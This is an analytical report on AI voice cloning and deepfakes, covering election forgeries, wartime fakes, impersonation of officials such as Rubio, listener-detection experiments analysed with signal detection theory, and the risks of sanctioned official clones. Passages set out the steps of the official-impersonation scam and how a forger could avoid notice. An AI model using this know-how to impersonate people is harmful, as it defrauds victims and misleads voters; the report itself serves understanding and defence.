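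Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and many commentators concluded that the fake had cost him the election. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated that a digitally altered video had swung the vote. The usual argument is that Šimečka had been ahead in the polls, the recording appeared when Slovak law forbade the media to discuss the election, and he then lost.

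De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reject the claim that a forged recording won Fico the election. Polls understated his support because his supporters distrusted pollsters and often refused to talk to them. Conditions also favoured him, since only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, many had long sympathised with Russia, and pro-Kremlin websites had been cultivating them for more than a decade.

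Their point about the polls is stronger than they make it. Exit polls, which also showed Šimečka in the lead, caused part of the excitement. Exit pollsters question people who have already voted, so anyone the recording had won over to Fico would have counted as a Fico voter. The gap between the exit polls and the result must therefore have another cause, most likely that Fico's voters were reluctant to answer. The same reluctance could account for much of his apparent deficit before the election. Fico's party won by about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes, which is more than AFP's estimate of the video's views. The video's true audience was larger because it also spread by email and in private chats, but to change the result, it would have had to persuade an implausibly large share of that audience.

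*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording brought disenchanted voters out for Fico, which would not have required anyone to change sides. The paper, written in early 2024, acknowledges that its analysis is speculative because data were lacking. The effect is possible, but the recording could easily have done the opposite, since people who hear that an election is rigged may see no point in voting. It may have shifted some votes, but nobody can say how many or in which direction.

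### Candidates' voices in the 2026 midterms

The best-known fake of the 2026 US midterm campaign was a video labelled as AI-generated. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, published an advertisement in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Texas Senate seat, appears to say to the camera, "Radicalised white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that Talarico never filmed it.

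This is a less clear forgery than Kramer's. The committee put its name to the advertisement and disclosed how it was made, so a careful viewer could not mistake it for a real broadcast, though someone who saw a clip without the label could. PolitiFact (2026) cites coverage of similar AI advertisements in the race for governor of Massachusetts and a Republican primary in Kentucky. Zelly Martin, whom PolitiFact interviewed, expected voters to have "a harder and harder time telling truth from fiction", and candidates to lose time answering for things they never said. Experts quoted by Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, worried that voters would begin to doubt real footage as well. These are expert forecasts rather than measured effects.

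The same caution applies to a warning that the FBI issued three weeks before the vote. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, reported that fraudsters were using candidates' names and AI-made voices to solicit fake donations and harvest personal data. But the FBI wrote that scammers "could exploit" the election, and its notice, an update of a similar one from 2024, named no victim or cloned candidate. The schemes it described in most detail were an investment pool that promised a payout if a candidate won, and a text or email that sent people to a false voter registration page. Neither needs a voice clone, although a call from the candidate would presumably help to sell the investment.

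### Voices in wartime

Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. That October, a TikTok account posted recordings that used a cloned voice of Omar al-Bashir, the country's former president, to criticise the current military leaders. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that TikTok removed the account after a BBC investigation, and treats the case as the earliest of its kind in the war. Al-Bashir had ruled for three decades, so people were likely to care what he thought of the generals, and as an ousted ruler he was badly placed to issue a credible denial.

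A recording from March 2024 did more visible damage. In it the RSF's commander, Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, appears to plot with civilian politicians before the war began. Mohamed attributes it to a member of the public, one of several who made such fakes as satire or to raise awareness. The footage was openly declared to be AI-generated, but that declaration was lost as people copied the footage and shared it as authentic, much as the disclaimer on President Trump's Fannie Mae advertisement disappeared between X and Truth Social. Sudan's national television, which had a stake in the war, also broadcast it, so anyone who checked the rumour against the official news would have found the fake confirmed.

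Mohamed reports that most disinformation in Sudan's war was false text or real pictures taken out of context, and that there were few convincing AI forgeries. But a clone of the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, also circulated, and a politician named Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for a genuine recording of himself. In Mohamed's account, people accepted or rejected recordings largely based on which side they supported.

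The forgery that best fits the fear of AI starting a war came from the Philippines, during a tense dispute with China over the South China Sea. In April 2024 a video appeared online with audio that imitated President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. ordering the armed forces to act against a foreign country. On 23 April his communications office said the audio was a deepfake and no such directive existed. There is no sign that any unit obeyed it, which is unsurprising because soldiers do not take orders from online videos. The more realistic danger was that the public, or a foreign government with little time to decide, would take the recording as evidence of what Marcos had ordered in private, but the denial was enough to prevent that on this occasion.

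In other cases the impostor needs to fool only one person. In June 2025 Ukraine's Security Service announced that Russian agents were posing as its officers to recruit Ukrainian civilians for sabotage. Civilians who thought they were working for their own side would have found it hard to check by asking other people. The Washington Post mentioned the announcement in a report on American cases but did not say whether the agents had cloned anyone's voice.

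### Messages to one person at a time

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the encrypted messaging app Signal with the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which is not the American secretary of state's email address. The impostor used text messages and Signal to contact at least five people: three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails imitating Rubio's voice. The State Department warned its staff in a cable dated 3 July, which became public when the Washington Post obtained it. The Post's article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Marco Rubio Impersonated with Voice AI reached senior government officials* (2025), reported that the authorities did not know who was responsible and believed the impostor wanted access to information or accounts. It is unclear whether anyone replied.

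Hany Farid, the forensics expert who had worried about Representative Wexton's clone being used as an excuse, told the Post that such an operation takes little skill. An impostor need only upload a short sample of Rubio's speech to a commercial service and tick a box confirming permission to use his voice. Farid said voicemail suits the purpose because it isn't interactive. The target can't ask a question that would expose the impostor, who can keep regenerating the message until it sounds right.

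Rubio was one of many officials impersonated. The FBI had already warned on 15 May 2025 that "malicious actors" had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials since April. Around the same time, someone breached the phone of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and contacted senators, governors and business executives in her name. In June, the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025), a joint advisory, referred readers to the FBI's notice.

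In December the FBI published a longer notice, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). The bureau now traced the activity back to at least 2023 and added members of Congress, Cabinet officials and senior figures in state governments to the list of people impersonated. The targets included officials' relatives and friends.

The impostor usually begins by texting about something the target knows well, then almost immediately asks to move to an encrypted app. There the impostor chats about current events or trade policy, offers a meeting with the president, or mentions that the target is in line for a seat on a company's board. The impostor may then ask the target to send a copy of a passport, wire money abroad, introduce them to someone else, or read out an authentication code. The code lets the impostor sync a device with the victim's contact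 list, which contains names and numbers for the next round of approaches. Each success makes the next easier because a message from a known contact's account is more credible than one from a stranger.

The voice helps convince the target that the secretary of state is really there, but much of the persuasion comes from the flattery and the subject matter, and the theft itself happens by text. The FBI advised people to listen closely for differences in tone and word choice, but acknowledged that a clone and the real person "can sound nearly identical". It also gave sounder advice, such as calling back on a number found independently.

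By October 2026, scammers were also using cloned voices to impersonate local police to ordinary residents. In Osceola County, Florida, scammers cloned the voice of Steve Moser, an officer in the sheriff's office, and left a resident a voicemail in a scheme involving fake arrest warrants. They also used his picture. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, calls Moser the sheriff, but she also quotes Chris Blackmon as sheriff, and the local television report she links to refers to a captain. Cole reports no loss of money. She found similar scams that week in Georgia and Pennsylvania, where reports did not mention cloning but noted that callers sometimes sounded like local officers. Most people barely know a sheriff's captain's voice, if at all, so it is unclear how much the clone added to the photograph and the threat of arrest.

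### Which forgeries come to light?

In Slovakia, police issued a warning about four hours after the video's first known appearance, and the full debunking came within ten hours. The White House disowned the Biden calls the day after people received them. The State Department circulated its cable about the Rubio impostor more than two weeks after the impersonation began, and the FBI issued its first public notice about two years after the earliest activity it later identified.

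A public fake is easier to expose than a private one, and audio quality has little to do with it. When a recording is public, the person it imitates soon hears about it and can deny it. Journalists can ask where the speaker was and whether the conversation happened, and specialists can examine the file. When an impostor leaves a message on a foreign minister's phone, only the minister hears it. Rubio could deny the messages sent in his name only after somebody had doubted them enough to ask. Officials declined to discuss what the messages said, and outsiders have no recording to examine, so they must rely on the State Department's word that AI produced the voice.

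The known private cases probably include too many failures, because a target who sees through a forged message may report it, while one who is taken in believes he has spoken to the secretary of state and has nothing to report. Counting these cases therefore gives a poor idea of how often the method works. Some targets have protection that the public lacks. A foreign minister has staff who can call the American embassy, while a retired resident of Osceola County who has just heard about a warrant for her arrest has much less help checking the claim.

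Kramer's robocalls fall in between. Each voter heard the message privately, but he sent it to so many that some were bound to call back, and he had it left on answering machines, which preserved copies. A forger who wanted to avoid attention would make fewer calls, speak to people live and choose recipients who don't know one another. He would reach fewer people, but theft can succeed with only a few victims.

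Exposing a fake quickly has limits. The debunking of the Slovak video did not reach everyone who had seen it, Telegram never removed the video, and the ban on election coverage kept the correction off the air before the vote. Sudan's television broadcast a recording after its makers had admitted it was synthetic. Journalists' fact-checks protect only people who hear about them and trust the journalists, and De Nadal and Jančárik point out that Slovaks' trust in the media was at a historic low.

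### Have the fakes moved votes?

Many researchers think that AI forgeries have had little effect on elections, and the record so far supports them. The American Prospect (2026) reported that election officials, platform managers and AI developers had braced for an "AI apocalypse" in 2024 that never came, and judged that the fakes voters did encounter, including the Biden calls, had limited impact. Researchers cited by De Nadal and Jančárik argue that an improvement in the quality of misinformation would go largely unnoticed, because most people get their news from mainstream outlets and see little misinformation of any kind.

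However, "small effect" often means that nobody saw an effect, and the available methods would miss many. If one in twenty of Kramer's calls had kept a voter at home, about 480 people would have lost their vote, and nobody could have detected it in the state's turnout or in Biden's comfortable win. A researcher with access to the calling company's list of numbers and election officials' records of who voted could compare the people who got the call with similar Democrats who did not. That would measure the effect of one forged message on the people it reached, a figure both sides of the debate lack.

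De Nadal and Jančárik dismiss the claim that a deepfake decided the Slovak election, but they also warn against underestimating such fakes. Misinformation is moving to messaging apps, where researchers cannot count it. Many of the reassuring studies cover countries with much higher trust in the news than Slovakia. And a fake does not need to reach many people if politicians such as Harabin and Marček pass it on, because a small, convinced minority can influence a whole political system.

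Evidence from 2024 is also becoming outdated. The American Prospect notes that viewers could then spot AI-made pictures by their extra fingers and AI-made clips by their single camera angle, and that campaigns feared a backlash if they used the tools. By 2026 a national party committee was publishing an AI-generated version of Talarico under its own name. AI-made audio had lost its obvious flaws earlier, as Huntley's call shows.

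The sceptics' evidence concerns votes, so it has little bearing on forged orders in a crisis. The worry there is a rare but very bad outcome, and a short run of harmless cases is little help in estimating how rare it is. Suppose ten forged presidential orders had circulated without setting off a disaster. That record would not rule out a risk of about one in four per order, because even at that risk all ten would be harmless about 5% of the time. Nobody believes the risk is that high, but that belief rests on knowledge of how armies handle orders rather than on counts of cases.

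It also does not cover private deception, where the harm is a stolen or emptied account. Cole reports that in February 2026 scammers used AI to clone the managing partner of a law firm, leading a private bank to transfer $108 million. The partner held no public office, but a finance minister's voice would probably have worked at least as well.

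## How well do listeners detect cloned voices?

Researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German computer-security institute, run an online game in which players hear a short clip of English speech and decide whether it is real or fake. In May 2026, Nicolas Müller and Choong published results from 1,768 players, who made 35,532 decisions about genuine recordings and clips from 138 speech-synthesis systems. This is the largest experiment so far on whether people can detect fake voices, and it repeated a game that 472 people played in 2021 with fakes from 13 older systems.

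The 2026 players caught 71.2% of the fakes, only slightly less than the 2021 players' 72.9%, even though synthetic speech had improved greatly in between. But accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so the 2026 players mistook more than a third of them for fakes. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the traces of synthesis but increasingly distrust real speech.

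Although the overall score on fakes was steady, detection varied widely between systems. Players caught 75.4% of the fakes from one older family of systems, 65.9% from autoregressive language models that take a voice sample as a prompt, and 61.3% from commercial services. ElevenLabs, one of those commercial services, supplied the software for the Biden robocalls and for the authorised clones of Adams, Wexton, Khan and Fedorov, so the 61.3% figure is the most relevant for officials.

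### Sensitivity and response bias

Accuracy depends both on how well listeners can hear a difference between real and cloned voices and on how readily they answer "fake". A listener who called every clip fake would catch every fake and reject every genuine recording without hearing any difference. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures the ability to hear a difference separately from the tendency to answer "fake".

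Signal detection theory assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of how artificial it sounds. Fakes sound more artificial than real recordings on average, but the two groups overlap. The listener sets a cutoff and calls everything above it fake. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average fake and the average real recording, measured in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is how far the cutoff lies from the midpoint between them.

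d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of fakes that listeners call fake, and F is the share of real recordings that they call fake. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that listeners cannot tell fakes from real recordings. A d′ of 1 gives an unbiased listener about 69% accuracy. A negative c means that listeners lean towards answering "fake".

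In 2021 players called 72.9% of fakes and 27.3% of real recordings fake, which gives a d′ of 0.61 + 0.60 = 1.21 and a c of almost zero. In 2026 they called 71.2% of fakes and 35.9% of real recordings fake, which gives a d′ of 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92 and a c of −0.10. These values are approximate because they come from percentages pooled over all players, but the direction is clear. The lower c means players leaned further towards "fake", as Müller and Choong say. The lower d′ means they also got worse at telling fakes from real speech, which Müller and Choong deny.

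Players rejected 35.9% of real recordings and caught 71.2% of fakes. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught about 80% of fakes. Their sensitivity also fell, but greater suspicion offset this loss, so their score on fakes stayed level. With a d′ of 0.92 and no bias, players would have been right about 68% of the time on both kinds of clip. By this estimate, lower sensitivity accounts for about five points of the 8.6-point fall in accuracy on real recordings, and greater suspicion for fewer than four.

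Müller and Choong recommend that media-literacy campaigns address excessive suspicion as well as fakes. A campaign might change how readily people judge a voice to be fake, but it could not restore their ability to hear the difference between real and cloned voices.

### Did the listeners change, or did the clips?

The players chose to take part and most were young, so they represent the whole population poorly. This can explain a change over time only if different sorts of people played in 2026 than in 2021, which may have happened. In 2021 native English speakers had a clear advantage and older players did worse, while in 2026 neither language nor age made much difference. The game is anonymous, so nobody knows how many people played in both years.

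The game also keeps a running score for each synthesis system and plays the ones that players usually catch less often. The 2021 game did the same, but the 2026 game had many more difficult systems to choose from. This rule lowers players' average score on fakes, so with a random selection they would probably catch somewhat more than 71.2% and have a d′ somewhat above 0.92. The rule applies only to fakes, so it cannot directly lower the score on real recordings.

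Voice cloning could also indirectly make listeners less likely to recognise real human voices. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of 50 people. One group heard them mixed with generic AI voices that did not copy anyone, and called the human recordings human 81% of the time. The other group heard them mixed with voice clones, and did so only 62% of the time. Both groups took part on the same day in October 2024, so a change in public attitudes cannot explain the gap, which is more than twice as large as the fall between 2021 and 2026. The researchers suggest that people who hear very convincing clones begin to second-guess themselves. A third group, which heard all three kinds of voice together, called the human recordings human 72% of the time.

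The real recordings in the Fraunhofer game also changed. In 2026 they came from three collections, including LJ Speech, in which one woman reads aloud. Players may well have found her voice artificial because many text-to-speech systems were trained on it and sound like her.

The game was supposed to play real and fake clips equally often, which would give an overall accuracy of about 67.7%. The published figure is 68.7%, which would fit if about 65% of the clips were fake, though the results may have been averaged in some other way. Players learn the right answer after every clip, so if they did hear more fakes than real recordings, they had a good reason to answer "fake" more often.

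The fall from 72.7% to 64.1% is therefore weak evidence that the public trusts recordings less than before. It shows that listeners reject more genuine speech when they have been hearing good fakes, which may also be how distrust spreads outside the game. Each player's answer to the first clip would be better evidence, because no fake had yet made them suspicious. Müller and Choong have released their data, including the number of each round, so other researchers could check this.

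### Clones of real people

Many of the fakes in the Fraunhofer game do not imitate anybody the player could know. Earlier research on fakes resembles the case of an official even less. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. It put people's accuracy at 55.5% across all media and at 62% for audio, the highest for any medium. The audio figure is based on few studies, most of which used tools that are now out of date. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, found only 12 papers that measured how well people detect fake voices, eight of them from 2024 or later. Five of the 12 put accuracy between 60% and 80%, and six found it lower.

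Barrington and colleagues used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American volunteers from two short recordings of each person, then played single clips to 300 listeners. The listeners correctly judged 67.4% of the real voices to be real and 60.8% of the clones to be fake. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.73 with a slight lean towards "real", whereas players of the Fraunhofer game leaned towards "fake". One listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

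Lavan and colleagues found almost no sensitivity. Their listeners called 58% of clones human, against 62% of real recordings, and d′ averaged 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the mixed experiment it was 0.13. The way the clips were prepared probably explains part of the difference from Barrington and colleagues' result. Lavan's team used only read sentences and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the human recordings and the clones. Breaths and clicks are some of the evidence that a speaker is human, so a d′ near zero probably understates how well listeners do with ordinary recordings. The team also discarded clones with obvious faults, but a competent forger would do the same.

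| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes | Correct on real speech | Correct on fakes | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer game, 2021 | 472 | 13 older systems | 72.7% | 72.9% | 1.21 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 1,768 | 138 systems | 64.1% | 71.2% | 0.92 |
| Gohsen and colleagues, sound only | 30 | Clones of four newsreaders | 70% | 63% | 0.86 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | ElevenLabs clones of 220 volunteers | 67.4% | 60.8% | 0.73 |
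| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | ElevenLabs clones of 40 speakers | 62% | 42% | 0.10 |

Lavan's team calculated d′ for each listener and averaged the results, while the other values were calculated from pooled percentages. The 2026 game's overall d′ overstates how well listeners detect commercial clones. Players caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial services and mistook 35.9% of real recordings for fakes, which gives a d′ of about 0.65, close to Barrington and colleagues' result.

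### Who is speaking?

These experiments measure whether a voice sounds human. In another experiment by Barrington and colleagues, 304 other people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The median fell to 11% when the clips came from two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to every pair.

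All the speakers were strangers to the listeners. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used the voices of 100 American public figures and collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners. Listeners judged two genuine recordings of the same person, taken from different interviews or podcasts, to be one speaker 69% of the time. They judged a genuine recording and a clone of the same person to be one speaker 59% of the time, and genuine recordings of two different people of the same gender and similar age and accent 26% of the time.

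Clones therefore look less convincing in Tang and Groh's data than in Barrington and colleagues' study, which reports 80%. But Tang and Groh's listeners also did worse on real voices, hearing nearly a third of the genuine pairs as two people. This is probably because the recordings came from different occasions. Yang and colleagues stress that one person's voice changes with mood, speaking style and recording conditions. It is fairer to compare how often a clone passes with how often a second real recording does. The figures are 59% for clones and 69% for real recordings in one experiment, and 83% and 100% in the other, so clones passed about 85% as often as real recordings in both. The comparison is rough, since one study gives averages and the other medians.

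Tang and Groh's figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier likelihood-ratio example. Listeners are about 2.7 times as likely (69 divided by 26) to say that a new recording matches a known speaker when it is that speaker as when it is a similar-sounding person. They are only about 1.2 times as likely to say so when it is the real speaker as when it is a clone. A listener's belief that the voices match is therefore modest evidence that the speaker is not an impersonator using his own voice, and almost no evidence that the recording is not a clone.

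A determined forger would probably do better than 59% by selecting the best clones, which Tang and Groh didn't do. Their clones varied a great deal. In 58% of the clone pairs, most listeners heard one speaker, in 26% most heard two, and the rest were ties. The study is also limited because all the clones in the main set came from one commercial system, and the ten most active listeners supplied 30% of the judgments.

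When somebody impersonates an official, who listeners think is speaking matters more than whether the voice sounds human. People who answer the phone and hear a familiar voice think about who is calling, and they consider whether a machine is producing the voice only if something has made them suspicious. Gail Huntley realised the robocall was a deception but did not realise that its voice was fake.

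The two experiments by Barrington and colleagues reflect this difference, as the realism group was told to look for AI and the identity group was not told that any voice might be artificial. If one listener in five wondered whether a cloned call was synthetic, and those listeners spotted the clone 61% of the time, only about 12% of all listeners would reject the call because it sounds like AI. The one in five is invented, but any low figure gives much the same result.

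Judging how realistic a voice sounds still protects people who are already suspicious, provided the official does not publish clones too. A clone with obvious flaws may also make others suspicious, as Khan's did in Lahore.

### Scam scripts and divided attention

Most listening experiments use neutral sentences, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of scam calls about a compromised bank account, a tax problem, a lottery win and a television prize. Two American men recorded the scripts, and software from Play.ht produced the same scripts in two generic voices, which were not clones of anybody. Twenty-two people judged 16 clips each and were right 37.5% of the time, which the paper describes as reliably worse than random guessing.

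It also reports a d′ of about zero, meaning listeners had almost no ability to tell human clips from AI ones. Their accuracy was 37.5% rather than 50% because they could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers scored as wrong. Someone who answered "uncertain" a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would score 37.5% on average. With only two possible answers and equal accuracy on human and AI clips, 37.5% would give a d′ of about −0.64, meaning listeners could hear the difference but tended to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

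The results for individual clips show that counting "uncertain" answers as wrong explains most of the shortfall at best. Of the 352 answers, 132 were right and at least 147 named the wrong source, so at most 73 (21%) were "uncertain". Listeners who chose a source were therefore right no more than 47% of the time. A d′ of about zero is possible, but it is the most favourable reading of the data. The claim that people do worse than chance depends largely on how the researchers counted "uncertain" answers.

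Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about people in general, because it comes from 22 listeners and four voices. The two men may not have been good actors. They were reading scripts with the "ums" already written in, and listeners tended to label flat delivery as AI. Most listeners mistook five of the eight human clips for AI and six of the eight AI clips for human.

Listeners took hesitations, breaths and emotion as signs of a human speaker, and smooth, even delivery as a sign of a machine. But the software could reproduce all three human signs, and nervous or bored people often speak smoothly and evenly. Listeners were also often confident when they were wrong, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has judged a call correctly.

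Gohsen and colleagues tested whether distraction makes people worse at detecting cloned voices. They trained an open-source system on at least an hour of speech from each of four television journalists, including Lester Holt of NBC and Sophie Raworth of the BBC. Thirty people judged clips in a laboratory. For half of the clips, they also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They got 68% right without the second task and 66% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

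This result is reassuring only about mild distraction, since thirteen of the participants found the two conditions equally hard and six found judging voices easier with the digits. The study was also too small to rule out a drop in accuracy of several percentage points. Accuracy rose to 75% when the same people heard clips over news footage that did not show the speaker. The researchers suggest that a second stimulus may sharpen attention. Some of the gain may instead come from practice, because the footage always came last, after each person had judged 48 clips, although the improvement between the two earlier conditions was not significant.

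### What practice, training and familiarity change

Players in the 2026 game got 67.0% right in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds got 71.0%. Improvement stopped after about 20 rounds. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from weaker players quitting sooner, and only 136 players were left by round 50. The rest probably came from the feedback after every clip, which people don't get after a suspicious phone call. People who rated themselves experts in information technology did about four points better than everyone else.

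Formal training helps a little. The survey by Sun and colleagues describes an experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners caught about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand raised that only slightly. In another experiment, undergraduates took a short course on cues such as pitch, pauses and audible breaths. Afterwards they answered "unsure" less often and did better on the clips they had been unsure about. General security training does not seem to help. Nine of the 22 listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes, and they got 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

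A warning that fakes are circulating is cheaper than training, but it may only make people more suspicious, which in signal detection theory means changing their response criterion (c) but not their sensitivity (d′). Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, note earlier evidence that warnings can lead people to reject more authentic clips without spotting more fakes.

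People who know a speaker may still fail to recognise a clone, although familiarity ought to help because they can compare the clone with their memory of the voice. In the best-known test, a 2021 experiment recounted by Gohsen and colleagues, German researchers cloned a university professor's voice and played it to people who knew him. These listeners recognised the voice as a clone only 37% of the time. They could also answer "no idea", however, so the other 63% of responses did not necessarily mean that they believed the professor was speaking. The same caution applies to the 37.5% in the scam study.

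Psychologists have also found that people who know a speaker are less likely to mistake two recordings of that person for two different people. This tolerance helps them recognise a minister who has a cold or is on a bad line. It could also lead them to excuse small flaws in a clone, but that is a guess, and the friends' ratings of cloned voices as less trustworthy, or no more trustworthy, are some evidence against it.

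Listeners may not recognise a famous person's voice. Tang and Groh asked listeners to name the first speaker in each pair from a list of four, with "I don't know" as a fifth choice. Listeners named the right public figure in only about 22% of trials. Most people would surely recognise their own president more often than that, but an experiment with unfamiliar voices may be a fair guide to how well the public can detect a clone of a deputy minister or a county sheriff.

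People also differ in what they can hear. Pasternak's team showed 80 people 30 videos each, some genuine and others with a manipulated voice, face or both. The 31 hearing participants caught 90.3% of the clips in which only the voice was fake, and wrongly rejected 11.2% of genuine ones. Listeners do far worse with sound alone, probably because they can't notice a mismatch between the voice and the face. Hard-of-hearing participants caught just as many of these voice-only fakes. Deaf participants without cochlear implants called 41.2% of them fake, a rate the researchers could not distinguish from their answers to genuine clips. Together, deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, including implant users, rejected 29.7% of the genuine clips. When officials warn the public to listen carefully for fakes, the warning doesn't help some citizens and may make them doubt real announcements.

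### Software does better, with exceptions

Müller and Choong ran a software detector on the same clips that their players heard. It was 94.5% accurate in 2026, compared with 95.5% in 2021, and beat the players by more than 20 percentage points in both years. Its accuracy exceeded 99% on four of the ten families of synthesis systems, but fell to 84.7% on diffusion systems and 83.7% on autoregressive language models, which dominate open-source speech synthesis.

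Those figures probably overstate how well detectors work in general. The researchers built this one themselves and trained it partly on their own private data. They also point out that detectors often fail on synthesis systems they were not trained on, which would include any new tool a forger used. In one comparison that Sun and colleagues describe, humans did better than software in some respects. They accepted genuine recordings more reliably than several detectors did, and caught some crude, robotic fakes that the software missed.

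Even a detector that is 94.5% accurate raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a broadcaster runs one on every clip it receives, one clip in 1,000 is fake, and the software errs equally often on real and fake clips. It would wrongly flag about 58 genuine recordings for each fake it caught. Such a detector is most useful on a recording that somebody already has reason to doubt.

### What laboratory clips leave out

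A person judging clips in an experiment knows that some are fake, can give them full attention and has no money at stake. Barrington and colleagues expect people outside the laboratory to pay less attention and be easier to fool. An ordinary phone line also carries a narrower range of frequencies than a sound file, which may remove some traces of synthesis. Listeners in the experiments often said they relied on background noise, but it had no measurable effect on their performance. It is an even less useful clue on the phone, where real calls are often noisy.

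Urgency is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. An impostor who claims that an account is about to close, or that a minister needs an answer within the hour, is trying to stop the target from thinking about the voice. Bhatti and colleagues wrote urgency into their scripts, but their listeners were paid $2.50 to fill in a survey and had no account at risk. Gohsen and colleagues' digit task took up some of their listeners' attention but didn't cause any fear.

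Some conditions missing from the experiments would help listeners. Clips in Barrington and colleagues' main study averaged about five seconds, while the fake Biden message lasted about 40, and listeners in the study judged longer clips more accurately. Context can also reveal a fake. Huntley rejected the robocall because Biden would not have told her to stay at home, a kind of clue that the short test sentences did not offer. Someone on a live call can also ask questions.

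Barrington and colleagues recommend getting a speaker to talk unscripted, because listeners judged unscripted speech more accurately than scripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people and 25 clips, median accuracy was 57% on scripted speech, 77% on unscripted speech and 83% on clips that combined the two. The advice is sensible but does not cover the messages that matter most here. Officials usually read their public statements from a script, so genuine statements sound like the kind of speech that listeners judge worst, and listeners cannot question a voicemail.

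Listeners who hear that something is wrong may still comply. Bhatti and colleagues cite research on telephone scams with human callers, which found that people often do what the caller asks even after voicing suspicion.

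## Does official use make impersonation harder to spot?

Some people who hear a cloned voice do notice that it sounds wrong. The argument against sanctioned clones is that official use will train those people to ignore what they noticed. It has four premises:

1. A voice that sounds synthetic warns people that a message may be a forgery.
2. Sanctioned clones put the same sound into genuine messages.
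3. The warning then loses value, because a synthetic sound no longer sets forgeries apart.
4. Citizens have no other check to use in its place.

If all four premises hold, every authorised clone makes impersonation a little easier, even if the clone itself deceives nobody. Each premise is plausible but faces a serious objection, and most of the disagreement is about the size of the effect.

### Does a synthetic sound warn anyone?

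Listeners detect so few voice clones that official use may do little to reduce their protection. In the earlier example, in which one listener in five wondered whether a call was synthetic, only about 12 in 100 rejected a forged call because it sounded like AI. Even if official use persuaded all 12 to ignore the sound, it would add at most 12 victims per 100 forged calls.

In a newer experiment, run in December 2025 and reported in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 Americans listened to 20 clips and marked any stretch that sounded artificial. Five clips were real, five were fully synthetic and ten mixed the two. Listeners marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, but this figure can understate how much they noticed. They could mark a clip by placing a single flag, which covered about half a second of a recording more than ten seconds long, so a listener who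 flagged a synthetic clip once scored as having missed nearly all of it. When the researchers pooled everyone's marks, all five synthetic clips came out as partly synthetic, so some listeners had noticed something in each.

Listeners also rated the synthetic clips as more mechanical and less expressive than the real ones. Erscoi and Kinnunen suggest people can sense something is wrong without acting on it. So listeners do get a warning, but it is mostly a vague unease that impostors can often talk them out of.

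Governments encourage people to act on that unease. In a 2026 notice about scammers who pose as its staff, the FBI repeated its advice to listen closely to tone and word choice. It also warned of AI-generated videos in which a senior FBI leader sends crime victims to a fake complaints site. Anyone who follows this advice treats a synthetic sound as a sign of fraud. As more people follow it, the warning becomes more useful, and official clones can do more to undermine it.

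### Are sanctioned clones too rare to matter?

Only a handful of serving officials are known to have used clones of their own voices, and Adams's cloned-voice calls, in five languages, made up roughly one in 700 of his office's robocalls. When so few genuine messages use a cloned voice, a voice that sounds cloned is still a good sign of forgery.

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran AI detectors over the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates for American office. They found that AI-generated text and images increased significantly between 2023 and 2025, and that campaigns often did not disclose them. They also cite an estimate by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, that nearly $80 million has been spent on broadcasting AI advertisements in the 2026 election cycle. These findings don't measure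 cloned voices, but they do show that campaigns have become comfortable with synthetic material, and a campaign that uses AI to write its emails may not hesitate long to clone its candidate's voice.

One of their results supports the objection. Incumbents' campaigns produced significantly less AI content than challengers' campaigns. The politicians whose clones would count as official messages are therefore adopting AI more slowly than their rivals, though rivals who win will become officials themselves.

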